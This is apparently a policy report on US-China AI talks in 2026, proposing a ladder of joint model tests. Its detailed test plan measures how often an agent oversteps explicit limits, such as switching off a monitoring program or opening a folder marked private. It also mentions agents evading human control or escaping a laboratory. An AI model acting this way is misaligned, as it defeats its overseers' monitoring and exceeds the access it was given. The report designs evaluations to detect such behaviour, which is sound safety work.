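The clearest difference between AI models and nuclear material is that models can be copied. The Trilateral Initiative's experts planned their inspections around the loss of about 1% of the monitored stock, which they thought could signal a strategic change. For the 34 tonnes of plutonium that each country had agreed to dispose of under a separate agreement, 1% would be 340 kilograms. Removing that much would leave a gap in the store, whereas a developer can copy a model's weights onto a few disks and leave the original in place.

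Models also change much more easily than plutonium in a sealed container. The test ban had a milder form of this problem because every bomb was a new object, so its monitoring rules applied to each large test. An AI agreement would likewise need to apply its method to each significant new version of a model.

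## What the United States and China could test together now

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI, and the American side had said it expected the talks to cover testing. Neither government had announced a joint test of an AI model.

### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* reports that the Americans raised the misuse of AI by China and others, while the Chinese protested against American "restrictions and pressure". The meeting produced no joint statement or project. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society still considered this the two countries' only concrete understanding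 on AI.

Experts disagree about what went wrong in Geneva. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), says the discussion drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political officials. Asia Society says that generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the channel and that no institution behind it could test a model. On either account, at least one side lacked people who could discuss a test in detail.

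Official talks then stopped for two years. On 19 May 2026, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed on a government dialogue about AI. The White House had made no matching announcement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were possible but hard to arrange between competitors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminal groups and other non-state actors.

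As of 21 July, the first AI talks under Trump still had no firm date, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which cites Reuters. Claims that the United States and China signed a safety pact in May or June don't fit that timeline.

At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are almost identical, except that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". The quoted passages mention risks, benefits and incidents, but not testing.

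On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump called minimal guardrails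 a good thing but said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. There is no public sign that officials exchanged testing practices in Shenzhen.

The chip dispute got worse the same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits with a rule that took effect the day the presidents met. The rule covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Some must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). China threatened countermeasures. At the end of November it also announced export controls on certain legged robots, as The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain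 robots and related technology* reported. The two presidents should next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### How much the talks could achieve

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to be a regular exchange between specialists, not a negotiation. Each side would start by explaining how it tests models before release for dangers involving hacking, weapons of mass destruction and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They might discuss red lines later. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and limits on open-source models would stay off the agenda. Anthropic's chief executive has already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

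In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Sheehan (2026) calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own models safer because that is in its interest, whatever the other does. They would still tell each other about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan does not expect either side to take the other's word, but he thinks a long technical conversation often reveals whether officials who claim to take a risk seriously have really thought about it.

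That is useful evidence, though a well-briefed delegation can sound serious about tests its laboratories never run. If both sides ran the same test and exchanged transcripts, each would see whether the other could do the work.

Chinese scholars have asked for something close to this. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views published around the Beijing summit, none of them official policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, along with joint or parallel exercises that simulate an AI emergency. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would include methods for evaluating models if the exchange is reciprocal, and says China would not accept "being folded passively into" assessment frameworks that the United States alone had defined.

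Dong goes further than the American authors by calling for continuous, independent and jointly designed verification. In Dong's account, Beijing can't separate an evaluation system built around closed American models from the interests of the companies that make them. Washington gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that no outsider has checked. Dong's independent tests would address both concerns.

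Some analysts doubt that the relationship can support much of this. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can support. He argued that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, considers such technology talks long on process and short on substance.

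The record so far supports the sceptics. McGuire's argument is strongest against limits on development, since a country that hopes to catch up has little reason to accept them. It is weaker against exchanging testing methods, which would not slow either country. McGuire himself thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

### Beijing's fear of containment and Washington's fear of leaks

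Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Catherine Thorbecke discusses the warning in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Bloomberg column published in The Korea Times. She thinks Chinese officials fear that Washington will use AI safety to justify blacklists and export controls, as it has used "national security". Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators also suspect Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

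The usual American reply is to keep the talks separate from economic competition. Thorbecke opposes trading concessions on tariffs or chips for safety promises, and Sheehan would walk away if China offered safety measures only to get the chip controls loosened. MacCarthy and Schonander add that Washington must not use the talks to hold back Chinese models.

This would be hard because the people who handle trade also handle the AI talks. Asia Society notes that the dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations that Bessent leads, and the Fudan scholars expect that origin to shift its focus to export controls. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That remark would give a Chinese official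 good reason to wonder what Washington might do with a bad test result. It may be best to start with a model from neither country, because its failures could not justify restrictions on a Chinese company.

American officials fear the opposite, that China will use cooperation to acquire technology. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model improved through distillation.

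Sheehan replies that some leakage is worth accepting. He argues that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Where a technical exchange is too risky, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

The principle is sound, but nobody can measure safety and capability precisely enough to apply it to a particular technique, so officials would have to decide by type of material instead. The United States would also benefit if Chinese developers tested more, because an agent that escaped from a careless Chinese laboratory could attack American computers as easily as Chinese ones. Thorbecke cites a finding by Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year.

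### A ladder of joint tests

The ladder below is original to this report. It combines these proposals with the conditions that made the allied tests work, and neither government has proposed it.

| Step | Conditions | What success would prove | How failure would show | Possible in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange of testing methods | Testers attend the talks and may discuss their work | Each side understands how the other tests for particular dangers | Officials read out statements and the testers never follow up | Yes |
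| 2. Parallel tests of a third party's open-weight model | Named institutes, agreed tests and settings, a referee, permission to publish | Both institutes can measure the same behaviour and explain any difference | Scores differ and one side refuses to show its transcripts | Yes, if both governments approve |
| 3. Parallel tests of each side's own open-weight models | The conditions for step 2, and a promise to keep the results out of trade policy | How published models from both countries behave under the same tests | One government withdraws, or publicises only its rival's bad results | Technically yes, but politically unlikely before step 2 has worked |
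| 4. Tests of closed models by a third party or in a sealed facility | Developers' consent, export permission, a trusted host, evidence of which model ran | How one version of a closed model behaved | Secrets leak, or the tested model turns out not to be the one in use | Not yet as an exchange between the two countries |
| 5. Tests that decide whether paused training may resume | A pause agreement, a pass mark, a binding verdict, a search for undeclared models | The declared model met the agreed condition | A government rejects the verdict, or training continues elsewhere | No |

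The obvious first step is to exchange testing methods. Bucknall and colleagues rated shared protocols as the least risky kind of cooperation, and Bessent has already said he expects an exchange. The testers could meet under the official dialogue or less formally first. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), officials and think tanks from both countries discussed AI in Beijing in August at a "Track 1.5" meeting, a format halfway between diplomacy and private contact.

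The incident channel is a practical first task for these testers because the two governments have not said what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would probably trigger use of the channel. He thinks technical staff could run it through existing safety institutes.

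American and Chinese testers could each read the same 50 transcripts of AI agents at work and mark which ones they would report to the other country. If they disagreed on 15, they would know which parts of the definition of a reportable incident to discuss. The transcripts could come from simulations, so nobody would have to disclose a real break-in.

The governments would learn more from testing their own countries' open-weight models, but the exchange would be uneven because China would be submitting its best models and the United States its second best. A promise not to publish a ranking might make the imbalance tolerable.

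Chinese law now looks less likely to hinder such tests than it did in the summer, when officials were discussing limits on the release of advanced models. In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies but excluded anything already in the public domain, including open-source releases. It also promised simpler licences for exports of open-source technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Six days later, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

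### Who could host tests of closed models

The two countries' export rules differ on remote use of closed models. China's draft rules would let foreigners use a Chinese model over the internet but would control its deployment on servers abroad. A Singaporean tester could therefore send prompts to a closed Chinese model, but moving the weights to Singapore would probably require a licence. In June, the US government showed that it can treat even remote use of an American model as an export, so the same tester might need an American licence to send prompts to a closed American model.

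Singapore is the strongest candidate for a neutral host. Its institute ran most of the Network's language tests, including some on a closed model, so it has the staff and the experience. Its main weakness is that it belongs to a group that excludes China, so Beijing could reasonably ask to send its own observers and to approve the tests in advance.

Switzerland is outside the Network and hosted the 2024 talks. However, its government took no part in the allied tests and would have to find a team. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which could in theory run a testing centre. Washington would almost certainly refuse, since Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A host both governments chose for one test would be easier to accept than a permanent world body.

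The choice of host matters less if the developer keeps control of the model. Anthropic or DeepSeek could bring a machine to a guarded room without an internet connection and run the model there while the host's staff supplied the tasks. The host would need skilled testers and good physical security, but it would never hold a copy of the weights. Both governments could inspect the room beforehand, and the developer could take the machine away afterwards.

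Once cryptographic attestation works for the largest models, it could show a government that was not at the test which version of the model ran. Until then, inspectors from both countries could check the hash of the model file as the developer loads the model, though this would not prove that customers use the same version.

The two governments cannot now use any such test to decide whether training may resume, because they have not agreed to pause it. Slowing down has some support in the industry. Thorbecke reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for "voluntary slowdowns" until developers had shared safety standards. Anthropic said in June that slowing down would probably be good, but admitted that a pause would be extremely difficult to enforce. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Both governments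 would be much better prepared for any future pause if their testers already knew how to get the same result from the same model.

### A plan for testing one model

A parallel test of one open-weight model from a third country needs the fewest concessions of any test on the ladder. A recent model from the French developer Mistral would work if it could use software tools well enough to act as an agent. The institutes would not need Mistral's consent, but they should tell the company what they were doing.

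The American testing centre at NIST and the Shanghai AI Laboratory would run the tests, and Singapore's institute would act as referee. The Chinese laboratory would need a written mandate from its government. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York before the September summit. They could exchange short letters that name the institutes and let them publish. The letters should also rule out using the results in decisions about trade or export controls.

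Before testing any behaviour, each institute would run the 1,319 maths questions of GSM8K on its own machines. This would catch the faults in marking and length limits that misled the allies in their pilot. It might also expose differences between chips, since the Chinese team might use Huawei processors and the Americans Nvidia's. The main test would begin only after the scores agreed within a margin set beforehand.

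The main test would measure how often an agent crosses an explicit limit. Each side would write 200 tasks, half in English and half in Mandarin, and both institutes would run all 400. The agent would do ordinary office work with simulated tools and no internet connection. For example, it might have to speed up a slow computer without switching off the monitoring program, or find a customer's address without opening a folder marked private.

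Both governments already have reasons to care about this behaviour. On 3 December, six American companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to announce, by the end of the year, a process for internal controls. One aim is to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such behaviour could also trigger an alert on the US-Chinese incident channel.

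The institutes could publish all 400 tasks before they started testing. This would ruin a test of a model still in training, because its developer could train it on the tasks, but Mistral could not change a file that both institutes had already downloaded. The institutes would need new tasks for the next model. Publication would reduce the legal risk, since China's draft controls exempt technology in the public domain and American export rules generally exempt published information.

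| Record | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the model file and the test code | Both institutes and Singapore | Before the first run |
| Tasks, settings, limits and marking rules | The public | Before the first run |
| Hashes of the transcripts | Singapore | As each task ends |
| Full transcripts and a list of technical failures | Both institutes and Singapore | Within two days of the last run |
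| Marks from the American and Chinese graders | Both institutes and Singapore | After both graders have finished |

With 100 messages per task, each institute would make at most 40,000 calls to the model. Grading would take more effort, because one American and one Chinese grader would each read all 800 transcripts from the two institutes, without knowing which institute had run each one. At ten minutes per transcript, each grader would need about 133 hours, or a little over three working weeks. Singapore would make the final decision when the graders disagreed.

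If the agent crossed the limit in about 10% of tasks, the standard error for each institute's result would be 1.5 percentage points. Both institutes would run the same tasks, so they could also compare results task by task, which is more sensitive than comparing totals.

Suppose the agent crosses the limit in 44 of the American runs (11%) and 24 of the Chinese ones (6%), including 14 tasks where it does so in both. It then crosses the limit only in the American run on 30 tasks and only in the Chinese run on 10. If the two set-ups were equivalent, each of these 40 tasks would be equally likely to be in either group. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so the institutes should look for a cause.

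The institutes would agree in advance on the threshold for an investigation. At the common 5% level, a split of at least 27 to 13 among 40 such tasks would trigger one. The institutes would then have ten working days to compare logs and propose corrections, which Singapore would approve only if they applied to both set-ups. The investigation would end after the affected tasks were repeated once. If the results still differed, the institutes would publish both figures and state that nobody had found the cause.

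The institutes would publish one report in English and Chinese within 60 days of the last run, whatever the results. Mistral would see the draft two weeks before publication and could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. If one government blocked the report, the other institute and Singapore could still publish the transcripts and their own analysis.

The publication rule may be the hardest part for Washington to accept. In June 2026, according to Asia Society, officials reportedly told the American centre to pause publication of its model evaluations while the administration carried out a new executive order. Bessent's letter would therefore have to exempt this test from that pause, and he would need support from the Commerce Department and the White House to write it.

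If Trump and Xi approved the terms in Miami, the institutes could plausibly publish their report around the middle of 2027. They would need about two months to write and translate the tasks, a month to run them, and up to two months to mark the transcripts and finish the report. Another dispute over chips could stop the work at any point. If that happened, Singapore could run the published tasks itself and compare its results with any transcripts it had already received.
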